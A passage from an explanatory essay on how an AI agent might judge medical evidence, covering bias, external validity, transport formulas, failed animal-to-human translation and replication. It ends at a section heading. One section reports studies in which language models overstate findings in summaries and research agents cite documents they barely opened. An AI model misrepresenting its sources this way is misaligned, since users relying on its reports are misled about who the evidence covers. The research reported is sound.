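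The same review also covered a related task, scoring the quality of whole guidelines. In both studies that compared a language model with people, the model was more lenient. In one study, its scores were 22 to 60 percentage points higher, depending on the aspect of quality.

Tests of newer models on these tasks are scarce. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) used ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but to check whether rheumatology papers reported the items on the STROBE checklist. The models were well suited to spotting the standard parts of a paper, and agreed less with junior reviewers about how studies had handled missing data. A paper can report every item on the checklist and still describe a badly run study. Today's strongest models may judge bias much better than ChatGPT-4o did, but an agent's developer would need to test that on trials that experts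 have already assessed, and count lenient errors separately from strict ones. A false "high risk" on the 48-person trial would deprive the woman of a supplement that might have helped a little, while a false "low risk" would make weak evidence look like grounds for changing her treatment.

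## External validity

External validity is whether a result found in one setting holds in another. Risk of bias threatens a separate property, internal validity, which is whether a trial's result is true of the people who took part. Even a flawless trial can produce a result that doesn't hold for the person an agent is acting for.

A study can differ from the user's situation in more than the people it enrolled. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) quotes a 1963 definition of the term that covers the "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" to which an effect extends. A result may fail to carry over because the study used a higher dose, because a nurse phoned every participant each week, or because the researchers measured something the user doesn't care about.

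Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions under which a result carries over. An agent needs those assumptions because every study differs from the user's situation in some way, and an agent that rejected a study for any difference would have no evidence left.

### Which mismatches matter in GRADE

GRADE deals with external validity mainly under indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to compare their question with the study researchers carried out, which may differ from the one planned. If researchers planned a long follow-up but cut it short for lack of money, the trial is direct evidence only about the shorter period.

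Reviewers decide whether to rate evidence down for a mismatch by judging how likely the mismatch is to change the size of the effect, which depends on what differs.

| What differs | Likelihood of rating down | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Patients are older or have other illnesses |
| Intervention | Intermediate | The dose differs, or many participants did not take the treatment |
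| Comparison | Substantial | A new drug competes with a placebo or an inferior older drug |
| Outcome | High | Researchers measured a stand-in for what patients care about |

The low likelihood for populations is based on Guyatt and colleagues' claim that relative effects seldom differ between kinds of patient. Absolute effects, however, differ a great deal. If a tablet cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter at any age, it prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 people whose risk is 4%, and 50 per 1,000 people whose risk is 20%. An agent can often take the relative effect from a trial in younger patients, but it should take the starting risk from data on people like its user.

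Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*, tested part of this claim by reanalysing the records of 128,331 people in 120 drug trials. They found no evidence that treatments worked better or worse in people who also had other illnesses. For some treatments, such as corticosteroids for asthma, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. Few participants had more than three other conditions. In the five trials of blood pressure drugs, the average age was 58 and only 8.6% of people had three or more. The result is reassuring about patients with one or two extra illnesses but is weak evidence about a frail person with six.

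A trial's headline result can measure the effect of a different treatment from the one a user is considering. In a trial with more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers invited some of them to have a colonoscopy, and many didn't go. The invitation reduced bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having the colonoscopy would reduce it by 45%, or about 6 per 1,000. A health service deciding whether to send invitations needs the 18% figure. The 45% estimate is more relevant to a user who asks an agent whether to book an appointment, but it carries more risk of bias because the people who went may have differed from those who didn't.

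A trial's choice of comparison treatment can mislead just as easily. Several large company-sponsored trials compared newer blood pressure drugs with atenolol, although earlier evidence had shown that drugs of its type worked less well than a low-dose diuretic. Such a trial can show that the new drug beats atenolol without showing that it beats the best available treatment. Among 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients into a comparison group after another trial had shown that a better treatment existed.

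Indirect evidence can be better than direct evidence. Reviewers wanted to compare how much bleeding mechanical and animal-tissue heart valves cause in patients on dialysis. Studies of such patients provided only very low-certainty evidence. But people with mechanical valves must take blood thinners for years, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding, and the reviewers had moderate certainty in this evidence even after rating it down for indirectness.

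Guyatt and colleagues expect a drug's harms to carry over between illnesses better than its benefits. An agent checking whether the plant extract is safe with blood pressure tablets could therefore look for trials that tested the extract for some other condition in people who also took such tablets.

### The antibodies and the new variants

Differences between patients seldom matter, but the covid-19 antibodies described earlier are an exception. They work by binding to the virus's spike protein, which had changed in the omicron variant and its descendants. The World Health Organization, which had recommended the drugs based on the early trials, reversed its advice.

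The trials were right about their own patients, so there was no reason to retract them. An agent that finds them today will see sound evidence of fewer deaths, and it has to search separately for what has changed since the researchers collected their data.

### Causes and their support factors

Under GRADE, reviewers judge whether an effect will differ, but they have to work out for themselves why it might. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's general answer is that a cause produces its effect only together with support factors, the other conditions that have to be in place. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. A good trial shows that a treatment worked where its support factors were present, but often doesn't reveal what they were.

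Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate this in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) with a nutrition programme that moved from Tamil Nadu, India, to Bangladesh. The original gave young children extra food and taught their mothers how to feed them. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, describes it as one of very few programmes in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period. Bangladesh ran a similar programme from 1996 to 2002, according to the nutrition network ENN, but it had little effect on children's nutrition.

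Cartwright and Hardie trace the difference to who controlled the food. In rural Bangladesh, husbands often did the shopping and mothers-in-law often decided how to share out meals, so educating mothers had less effect on what children ate. Some families also gave the child the extra food in place of a normal meal or shared it with others.

"Teaching mothers improves children's diets" was true in Tamil Nadu because mothers there had enough control over the food. A more general version, "teaching whoever controls a child's food improves the child's diet", might have held in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh. From that version, planners in Bangladesh would also have known to find out first who controlled children's food.

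This explanation is plausible, but comparing two programmes can't establish it. Heaver credits Tamil Nadu's success to good strategy, strong commitment and careful design in the field. These are support factors too, and any of them could have been weaker in Bangladesh. A later maternal nutrition programme in Bangladesh set out to involve husbands and mothers-in-law. The Communication Initiative reports that its researchers credited the programme's success to a well-designed package, high-quality delivery and wide coverage, so we can't tell how much the relatives' involvement contributed.

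Cartwright's account may help explain why GRADE's relaxed rule about patients suits drugs better than social programmes. Many of a drug's support factors are parts of human biology that most patients share, whereas a programme's include family customs and competent staff, which vary much more from place to place.

A drug's effect still depends on behaviour, however. The woman's blood pressure tablet works only if she takes it, and the reminder on her phone may be why she does. If the assistant switched off the reminder but left the prescription in place, it could remove a support factor without detecting that it had changed her treatment.

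The difficulty with support factors is that nobody can list them all. An agent needs some way to decide which ones to check.

### Comparing mechanisms

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), another philosopher, Daniel Steel, describes a related problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result to a new population, we need to know that the treatment works the same way there. But if we know how the treatment works there, we no longer need the original study.

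*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals to people, sets two requirements for a method of extrapolation. The method must justify extrapolating even when the studied population and the target differ in ways that affect the result, and it must rely on only limited information about the target, which is the population or person the result is meant to apply to. The paper proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a treatment produces its effect in the studied population. They then compare the studied population with the target only at the steps where a difference is most likely, and assume that the other steps are alike.

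The covid-19 antibodies show how little information this can take. The drugs had to bind to the spike protein before they could do anything else, and the spike protein was known to have changed in omicron. A laboratory test of binding gave the World Health Organization good reason to expect the drugs to fail, even though nobody had measured deaths among treated omicron patients.

A favourable test would have been weaker evidence, because a drug can pass one step and fail at the next. This is one reason success in animals so often doesn't carry over to people. A single broken step can stop a treatment from working, so an agent predicting success has to consider every step that might plausibly differ between animals and people.

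The agent could look up how the plant extract and the woman's tablet each lower blood pressure. If both block the same enzyme, the extract may add little to the tablet. If the kidneys clear the extract, her age matters more, since kidney function tends to decline with age. These are specific questions that a search might answer, unlike the question of whether she is "similar enough" to people in the trials.

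Comparative process tracing fails when nobody knows the mechanism, as with many plant extracts. It is also harder to apply to a programme that nobody has yet run in the new place, because there is no process there to examine. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott treats many difficulties in research on language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation. A sound finding about a small model from 2024 may not hold for the model inside a current agent.

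### The transport formula

When researchers know which factor changes a treatment's effect, they can calculate the average effect to expect in another group. Suppose a treatment improves a symptom score by 20 points in people under 65 and has no effect in people 65 or older. In a trial where 80% of patients are under 65, the average improvement is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 points. In a target group where only 25% are under 65, it is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0, or 5 points.

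Pearl and Bareinboim call the general version of this calculation a transport formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all subgroups z

The left side is the probability of outcome y in the target population if everyone there receives treatment x. "do(x)" means that someone assigns the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing who chooses it. P refers to the trial population and P\* to the target. For each subgroup z, such as an age group, the formula weights the outcome's probability in the trial by that subgroup's share of the target. The treatment's effect is the formula's result for the treatment minus its result for the comparison.

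An agent usually acts for one person, which simplifies the calculation. A 74-year-old is in the older group, so she should expect an improvement of 0 points. An agent would overstate her likely benefit if it told her to expect 16 points, which is the trial's result, or 5, which is the average for a group that includes younger people.

The formula is valid only if people of the same age respond alike in both populations. The trial must also have included enough people from each subgroup to estimate the effect in it, and the agent must know the make-up of the target population. Finally, the treatment must not change the factor that defines the subgroups. Treatment does not change a person's age, but it can change blood pressure measured afterwards, so subgroups defined by that measurement would need a different formula.

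Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to anything that may work differently in the two populations. In the age example, a marker points to age because the populations have different age mixes. No marker points to the outcome because people of the same age are assumed to respond alike in both populations.

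A set of algebraic rules then determines whether the trial results and ordinary observations of the target population are enough to calculate the effect there. If every factor has a marker, the populations may have nothing in common, and the trial can't help. The rules can't show whether the diagram is correct, so using them still requires the kind of knowledge that Steel and Cartwright discuss.

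Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise. In the example, the estimate for the target group gives three-quarters of the weight to older people, who made up only a fifth of the trial. If scores vary equally in both age groups, its margin of error is about 1.7 times that of the trial's own average.

The subgroup effects may not be real, since researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. One protection is to state the expected difference in advance. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, examined 356 plans for reviews that pool individual patients' records from several trials. Subgroup comparisons were included in 336 of the plans, but only 12 of those gave the expected direction of any difference. The researchers also found 166 published reports of these reviews, only 32 of which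 clearly matched their plans on which subgroups to compare. An agent should check whether anyone predicted a subgroup effect, such as "works only in under-65s", before relying on it.

### When nobody measured the factor that differs

Suppose the trial in the example never recorded age. Its average benefit of 16 points is equally consistent with a treatment that helps younger people by 20 points and older people by 0, one that helps everyone by 16, and one that helps younger people by 12 and older people by 32. The expected benefit in the target group would then be 5, 16 or 27 points respectively, and the trial's results can't show which.

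Researchers may have recorded something related to age, but using it in place of age can give badly wrong results. Suppose they recorded only whether patients owned a smartphone, and that 80% of younger people and 20% of older people own one in both populations. Of every 100 patients in the trial, 68 own a smartphone, and 64 of those are young, so owners improve by 18.8 points on average. Half of the 32 non-owners are young, so non-owners improve by 10 points on average.

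In the target group, 35% of people own a smartphone. Reweighting by ownership predicts 0.35 × 18.8 + 0.65 × 10, or about 13 points, but the true figure is 5. The error arises because smartphone owners in the target group are older than those in the trial and respond differently to the treatment.

Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which language skills stand in for age in Los Angeles and New York. They add that if the two cities had the same age mix and New Yorkers learned the language younger, the original result would apply without adjustment. The recorded data could look the same if the age mixes differed. An agent can tell which calculation is right only if it knows why the populations differ, so it should not reweight by whatever characteristics a paper happens to report.

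### Summaries that widen the claim

An agent can't make these checks unless it knows whom a study covered, and language models often drop that information when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

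Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state a generalised conclusion. The odds were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and about 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3. Summaries from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide had beaten a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the duration and the placebo.

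Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. The table shows results for the four newer models that received both prompts. They summarised 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple prompt | Generalised conclusions, accuracy prompt |
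|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles, then compared the results with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

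These figures measure changes in wording, some of them slight. Even changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted, and the researchers didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. An agent deciding whether to order something for a 74-year-old needs to know the age range studied, though a reader who only wants the gist may not.

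The models in that study are now old. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven newer systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, though with a different method. They looked for conclusions in long research reports that were broader or more decisive than the cited documents justified, and had a language model score each one. A common fault was stating a result from one experimental setting as a general truth. On one set of questions, the share of conclusions with a material problem was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the problems the scoring model flagged.

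One likely cause is that the agents had barely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they often worked from short search extracts that may have left out a study's limits. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to its evidence. The share of conclusions with a material problem fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

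Models may also read broad claims too broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" and asked how widely each applied, from only the people studied to all people. Laypeople judged the conclusions to apply more widely than most scientists did, and the models judged them to apply more widely still. So if one model drops a study's limits, a second model that reads the shortened claim may apply it even more widely than the wording requires.

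An agent can guard against applying a finding too broadly by recording in its notes, in the past tense, who was studied and what happened. "The extract lowers blood pressure" would seem to apply to a 74-year-old woman. "In 11 trials, adults aged 18 to 45 who took no blood pressure tablets had readings 4 points lower with the extract than with a dummy pill" makes it clear that the trials included no one her age.

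## What failed translation from laboratory to clinic teaches

The mouse study in the supplement case is even less directly applicable to a 74-year-old woman than the trials in adults under 46. To decide how much weight to give the study, an agent can start from the base rate, which here is how often treatments that helped animals have gone on to help people.

### From animals to approval

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) draws on 122 systematic reviews that followed treatments from animals to people. The table covers treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. A treatment counts as approved if the US Food and Drug Administration approved it or if British or Swiss guidelines recommended it.

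| Field | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart, circulation and stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Most of the fields contain few treatments. The 20% for cancer, for example, is three out of 15. The overall rates are probably too favourable, because researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where something has already succeeded. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first animal study was published after the first clinical one.

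Ineichen and colleagues also report "an 86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, they compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were. Averaged across treatments, clinical studies were positive 86% as often as animal studies. This ratio is not the chance that a treatment that works in animals will work in people. An 86% chance of that would be hard to reconcile with a 5% approval rate. Overall, 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials were positive.

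The ratio of clinical to animal success rates can be high even when animal results don't help in choosing between treatments. Suppose two drugs each succeed in 80% of their animal studies. One then succeeds in all its clinical studies and the other in 40%. Their ratios are 1.25 and 0.5, which average about 0.88, but nobody could have told from the animal studies which drug was better.

A positive clinical study is also a long way from approval. Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if its authors concluded that the treatment had helped on any outcome. Many early studies are small and have no comparison group. The team suspects that animal studies and early clinical studies often share design faults. If so, their results agree partly because both overstate the benefits of treatment.

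Some treatments that work never win approval. In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) lists poor commercial prospects, lack of funding and manufacturing difficulties among the reasons, even though he favours replacing animal experiments. The 5% approval rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often animal results hold true in people.

### The stroke drug NXY-059

In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery starves part of the brain of blood. The drug NXY-059 neutralises free radicals, reactive molecules that can damage the starved tissue. It protected the brains of rats, mice, rabbits and marmosets. Together, the animal studies met every criterion that a panel from universities and industry had set for stroke drugs, including success in more than one laboratory and in primates.

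The first large trial, SAINT I, randomly assigned 1,722 patients to a 72-hour infusion of the drug or a placebo, starting within six hours of the stroke. After 90 days, the odds of less disability were 1.20 times as high with the drug as with the placebo (plausible range 1.01 to 1.42). Patients given the drug did no better on a neurological examination or in everyday activities such as washing and dressing.

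An agent reading this in 2006 would have found a large randomised trial with a statistically significant benefit. If we treat the range as a bell curve, the result was about nine times as probable under a true ratio of exactly 1.20, the assumption most favourable to the drug, as under no effect. An agent that started with a 0.05 probability that the drug worked, based on the approval rate above, should have ended no higher than 0.32.

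The second trial, SAINT II, enrolled 3,306 patients. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reported its odds ratio as 0.94, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 1.06. By the same method, this result was over a thousand times more likely if the drug did nothing than if the true ratio was 1.20. *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke* (Diener, Lees and colleagues, 2008) pooled both trials and found a ratio of 1.02. Death rates were almost equal, at 16.7% with the drug and 16.5% with the placebo.

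*Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* re-examined the animal data, pooling nine publications that had measured the volume of dead brain tissue in a total of 408 animals. The drug had reduced that volume by 43% on average, but the reduction depended heavily on the experimenters' methods.

| Feature of the experiment | Reduction with it | Reduction without it |
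|---|---|---|
| Animals assigned at random | 20% | 53% |
| Experimenter unaware of which animals would get the drug | 25% | 54% |
| Animals with high blood pressure | 18% | 48% |

Only three of the nine publications reported random assignment, and some of those three may not have truly randomised. In an earlier survey, some authors thought they had randomised because they picked animals "at random from the cage". An experimenter who does this may catch the slowest animals first and put them all in one group.

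The panel's criteria included randomisation and blinding, but people had checked them against the animal studies as a whole. Only one publication met all the quality criteria. An agent that ticks off "randomised", "blinded" and "replicated" across a set of papers can make the same mistake, because a flaw in one experiment remains even if another experiment avoids it.

### CAST and surrogate outcomes

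A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as a blood value, that stands in for what people care about, such as survival. Researchers use surrogates because changes in them occur sooner and in more patients than deaths do.

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that can lead to a fatal rhythm. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people whose extra beats had already responded to one of three drugs, so the surrogate outcome, suppression of extra beats, had improved in every patient before the comparison with a placebo began.

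According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common. The researchers stopped testing both drugs early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they continued testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, but stopped that early too because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

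A drug can improve a surrogate and still do harm because it has other effects on the body. More or better evidence about the surrogate wouldn't reveal that harm. Before CAST, an agent could have correctly rated the claim "flecainide suppresses extra beats" as high certainty, then used it to recommend a drug that raised the risk of death.

Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that Howick uses it to argue that statistical evidence from trials deserves more trust than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman argues that the financial interests of drug companies had distorted the evidence, so the case is not a fair comparison of the two. Either way, an agent in that position should have looked for a trial that counted deaths, and would have found that none existed.

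CAST's result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors have extended the trial's warning to people with quite different heart conditions, although everyone in the trial had had a heart attack.

Blood pressure is also a surrogate. It has a much better record than extra heartbeats, because several kinds of drug that lower it have also prevented strokes. But nobody has counted strokes among people taking the extract, which might have effects that those drugs lack.

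### Repeating the experiments

When a treatment fails in people, the animal result may have been wrong, or it may hold only in animals. Repeating the experiment in the same species helps to show which.

In 2012 Begley and Ellis reported that Amgen had tried to repeat a set of promising findings, mostly in cancer research, and had reproduced only 11% of them. Bayer had reported a success rate of 25%. Both drug companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so outsiders couldn't check whether the original work was at fault.

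The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which did similar work publicly, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles. For example, the data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were publicly available for only four of the 193 experiments.

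Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, analysed the 158 effects in the completed replication experiments. Where the original papers gave numbers, the team used five tests of success, such as whether the new result was statistically significant in the same direction. At least three of the five tests were passed by 40% of the original positive effects and 80% of the original findings of no effect. The median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications.

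Only 3 of 25 positive effects in animals were statistically significant in the same direction when repeated, compared with 39 of 72 in cells and other non-animal experiments. However, the effects shrank by similar proportions, 84% in animals and 78% in the rest. The animal effects had been smaller to begin with, so after shrinking they were more often too small for a small experiment to distinguish from zero. Errington and colleagues conclude that the size of the original effect predicts replication better than whether the experiment used animals.

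Prominent cancer papers might be unusual, since surprising results attract attention. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead randomly sampled Brazilian life science papers and chose experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. According to *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments.

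The Brazilian team later corrected errors it had found in its own data. The corrected analysis covers 45 experiments, and the success rate ranges from 20% to 44% across five criteria. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original experiments and 8% in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team had selected only experiments with significant results. Many replications also had less statistical power than planned, which made significance harder to reach. Researchers who had read only summaries of the experiments predicted moderately well which ones would replicate, so a careful reader can learn something from the description alone.

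*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares laboratory research to a diagnostic test for picking out treatments worth trying in people. On this view, a moderate rate of false positives may be acceptable, because clinical trials will catch them. An agent that buys a supplement on the strength of a mouse study has no such trial to catch a false positive before it acts.

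### Why treatments fail in people

There is strong evidence that *animal experiments that are biased or use too few animals* contribute to failed translation. It comes from the two replication projects and from a research institute that retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in a type of mouse in which earlier studies had reported benefits. None of the drugs worked, and eight had already failed in clinical trials involving thousands of people. Differences between mice and people can't explain those results, because the drugs failed in the mice too.

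Sueur disagrees that better experiments would solve the problem. He points out that more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects, and takes this as a sign that the gap between animals and people is real. But we would also expect smaller effects if careless methods exaggerate results. To support his view, we would need to know whether treatments that pass rigorous animal tests fail in people as often as other treatments.

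Bias only partly explains NXY-059's failure in the clinic, since the drug still reduced damage by 20% in the randomised experiments. With so few publications, it is also hard to separate the effect of randomisation from other differences between the studies.

Unpublished negative results could have made the stroke drug NXY-059 look better than it was. For *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, Bath, Gray and colleagues obtained data from the manufacturer and the original researchers on 15 studies, four of them unpublished. They found signs of publication bias, but the drug still protected the 332 treated animals compared with the 253 untreated ones. Missing studies therefore don't seem to explain the whole effect, though other unpublished studies may exist.

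*Differences between species* are harder to demonstrate. *NXY-059, a Failed Stroke Neuroprotectant, Offers No Protection* (Antonic, Dottori and colleagues, 2018) tested the drug on human neurons grown from stem cells. The drug had no effect over a thousandfold range of concentrations, while a mixture of other antioxidants gave marked protection. This supports the idea that NXY-059 doesn't work on human neurons, but it might still protect a living brain through the blood vessels, which a dish of neurons lacks. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab is a clearer case. It worked in both animals and people, but in people it had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry.

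A clinical trial run under different conditions from the animal studies can fail even when the animal result would hold for people treated the same way. Only 7% of the animals given the stroke drug NXY-059 had high blood pressure, compared with 77% of the patients in the SAINT II trial. The median animal received the drug 145 minutes after its stroke, while patients waited 228 minutes on average. Cardiac arrest research has a similar gap, with drugs given after about 9.5 minutes in animals and 19.4 in people.

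Diener and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Among treated patients with blood measurements, 96% had drug concentrations well above those that had protected animals. Patients treated within four hours benefited no more than those treated later. But only about 2% of patients in the two trials started treatment within two hours, so the trials barely tested treatment as early as is common in the laboratory.

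None of these explanations fits NXY-059 perfectly, and several are probably true at once. An agent needs to run different searches depending on which ones apply.

| If the likely problem is | Would a better animal study help? | What the agent should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or small experiments | Yes | Random assignment, blinding and a repeat by another laboratory |
| Unpublished results | Only alongside the missing studies | Registered studies without results; reviews that obtained unpublished data |
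| Differences between species | No | Trials in people, or at least tests on human tissue |
| Different conditions | Yes, if it copies the patient's situation | The dose, timing and other illnesses in each study |

Suppose the extract lowers blood pressure in mice by blocking an enzyme that barely affects blood pressure in people. A flawless repeat with a thousand mice would make the mouse result more certain, but the woman would learn nothing new about the extract's effect in people. If instead the original experimenters had put the calmest mice in the treated group, the repeat would be very useful, because it would probably show that the extract doesn't lower blood pressure even in mice.

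A drug's failure in a trial is also weak evidence against the theory behind it. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* interprets the SAINT II trial as a failure of one molecule, given at a particular dose and time to a particular group of patients. An agent shouldn't cite the trial as proof that free radicals play no part in strokes.

### A starting probability for the mouse study

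Positive animal results are so common that a study in which an extract lowered blood pressure by a fifth in 30 mice should barely change an agent's estimate that the extract works in people. Suppose researchers test 100 treatments in one animal study each, 20 of the treatments would work in people, and 79 of the studies are positive, the same rate as in Ineichen and colleagues' sample. Even if all 20 treatments that work give positive results, 59 of the 80 that don't work must also do so. A positive study therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.36, and it raises the probability that a treatment works from 0.2 to at most about 0.25.

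An agent can instead take its starting probability from the record of treatments that have been through animal testing. It must then leave out the likelihood ratio for the mouse study, because the starting probability already accounts for such treatments usually looking good in animals. The next table shows the result of adding the small human trial, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Base rate | Starting probability | After the small trial |
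|---|---|---|
| Approval, for heart, circulation and stroke treatments | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Approval, for all treatments | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Positive randomised trials, for treatments with at least five animal studies | 0.50 | 0.80 |

These rows differ widely, and each is open to objection. Approval is the wrong event to count, because a plant extract can lower blood pressure without anyone seeking approval for it. Many of the treatments in the first row were for stroke or cardiac arrest, which are much harder to treat than high blood pressure. The last row covers only treatments that someone thought worth a randomised trial, and it counts trials rather than treatments.

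Other reviews give still more success rates to choose from. *Animal to human translation* describes a study of 101 articles that announced promising new treatments on the basis of animal data. Researchers had tested 16 of the treatments in clinical trials and found positive results for 12, which is 75% of those tested but 12% of those announced. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviews rodent research on acute injuries. Only 3 of the 83 drugs with known outcomes in people were clear successes, but 29 had approval for some other condition. Sueur, too, warns against applying one rate to all animal research.

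An agent can't calculate which class the extract belongs to. It can look for a more closely matched class, such as plant extracts that lowered blood pressure in mice and later went into human trials. If it finds none, it can try several starting probabilities and see whether its decision changes.

The choice of starting probability matters much less when there is good human evidence. The systematic review's result was a drop of 4 points, with a range of 2 to 6. Assuming a bell curve, that result is about 2,000 times as probable if the extract lowers blood pressure by 4 points as it is if the extract does nothing. If the trials were sound and none were missing, even a starting probability of 0.01 would rise to about 0.95 for adults aged 18 to 45 who take no tablet. There are no such trials for people like the woman, so the starting probability still matters a great deal for her.

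## Excluding weak evidence or discounting it

Once an agent has judged its sources, it can ignore those below a quality threshold, or use them all and give the weaker ones less weight. Medical reviewers usually set a threshold. In *Down with the Hierarchies*, Stegenga (2013) quotes a 1981 article that advised readers to "discard at once all articles on therapy that are not about randomized trials". In the supplement case, that rule would keep the small trial and the systematic review but remove the mouse study, the seller's blog and any post from a customer who felt dizzy.

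### The requirement of total evidence

The main argument for using all the evidence, even when some of it is weak, comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. His 1950 requirement of total evidence is that people should base a degree of belief on all the relevant evidence they have.

Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, explains why with an example. The chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, but it is 95% if the barometer has fallen and 15% if it hasn't. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Someone who ignores the barometer leaves the umbrella at home, because carrying it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2. If the barometer has fallen, carrying it is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1, or 2.8. These figures imply that the barometer falls about one day in 16, so checking it gains about 0.18 a day on average.

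The statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence can't make people's expected results worse, whatever they value. They can still do what they would have done without the evidence, and they change course only when another action has a better expected result.

The evidence does have to be nearly free, and Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, objects that researchers often leave out data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. For an agent, it matters more to estimate the probabilities well, because Good's proof doesn't protect those who misjudge what their evidence is worth. Suppose someone has rigged the barometer to fall at random. The chance of rain after a fall is then still 20%, and a walker who trusts the barometer loses 0.2 on average each time it falls.

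### How weak evidence swamps good evidence

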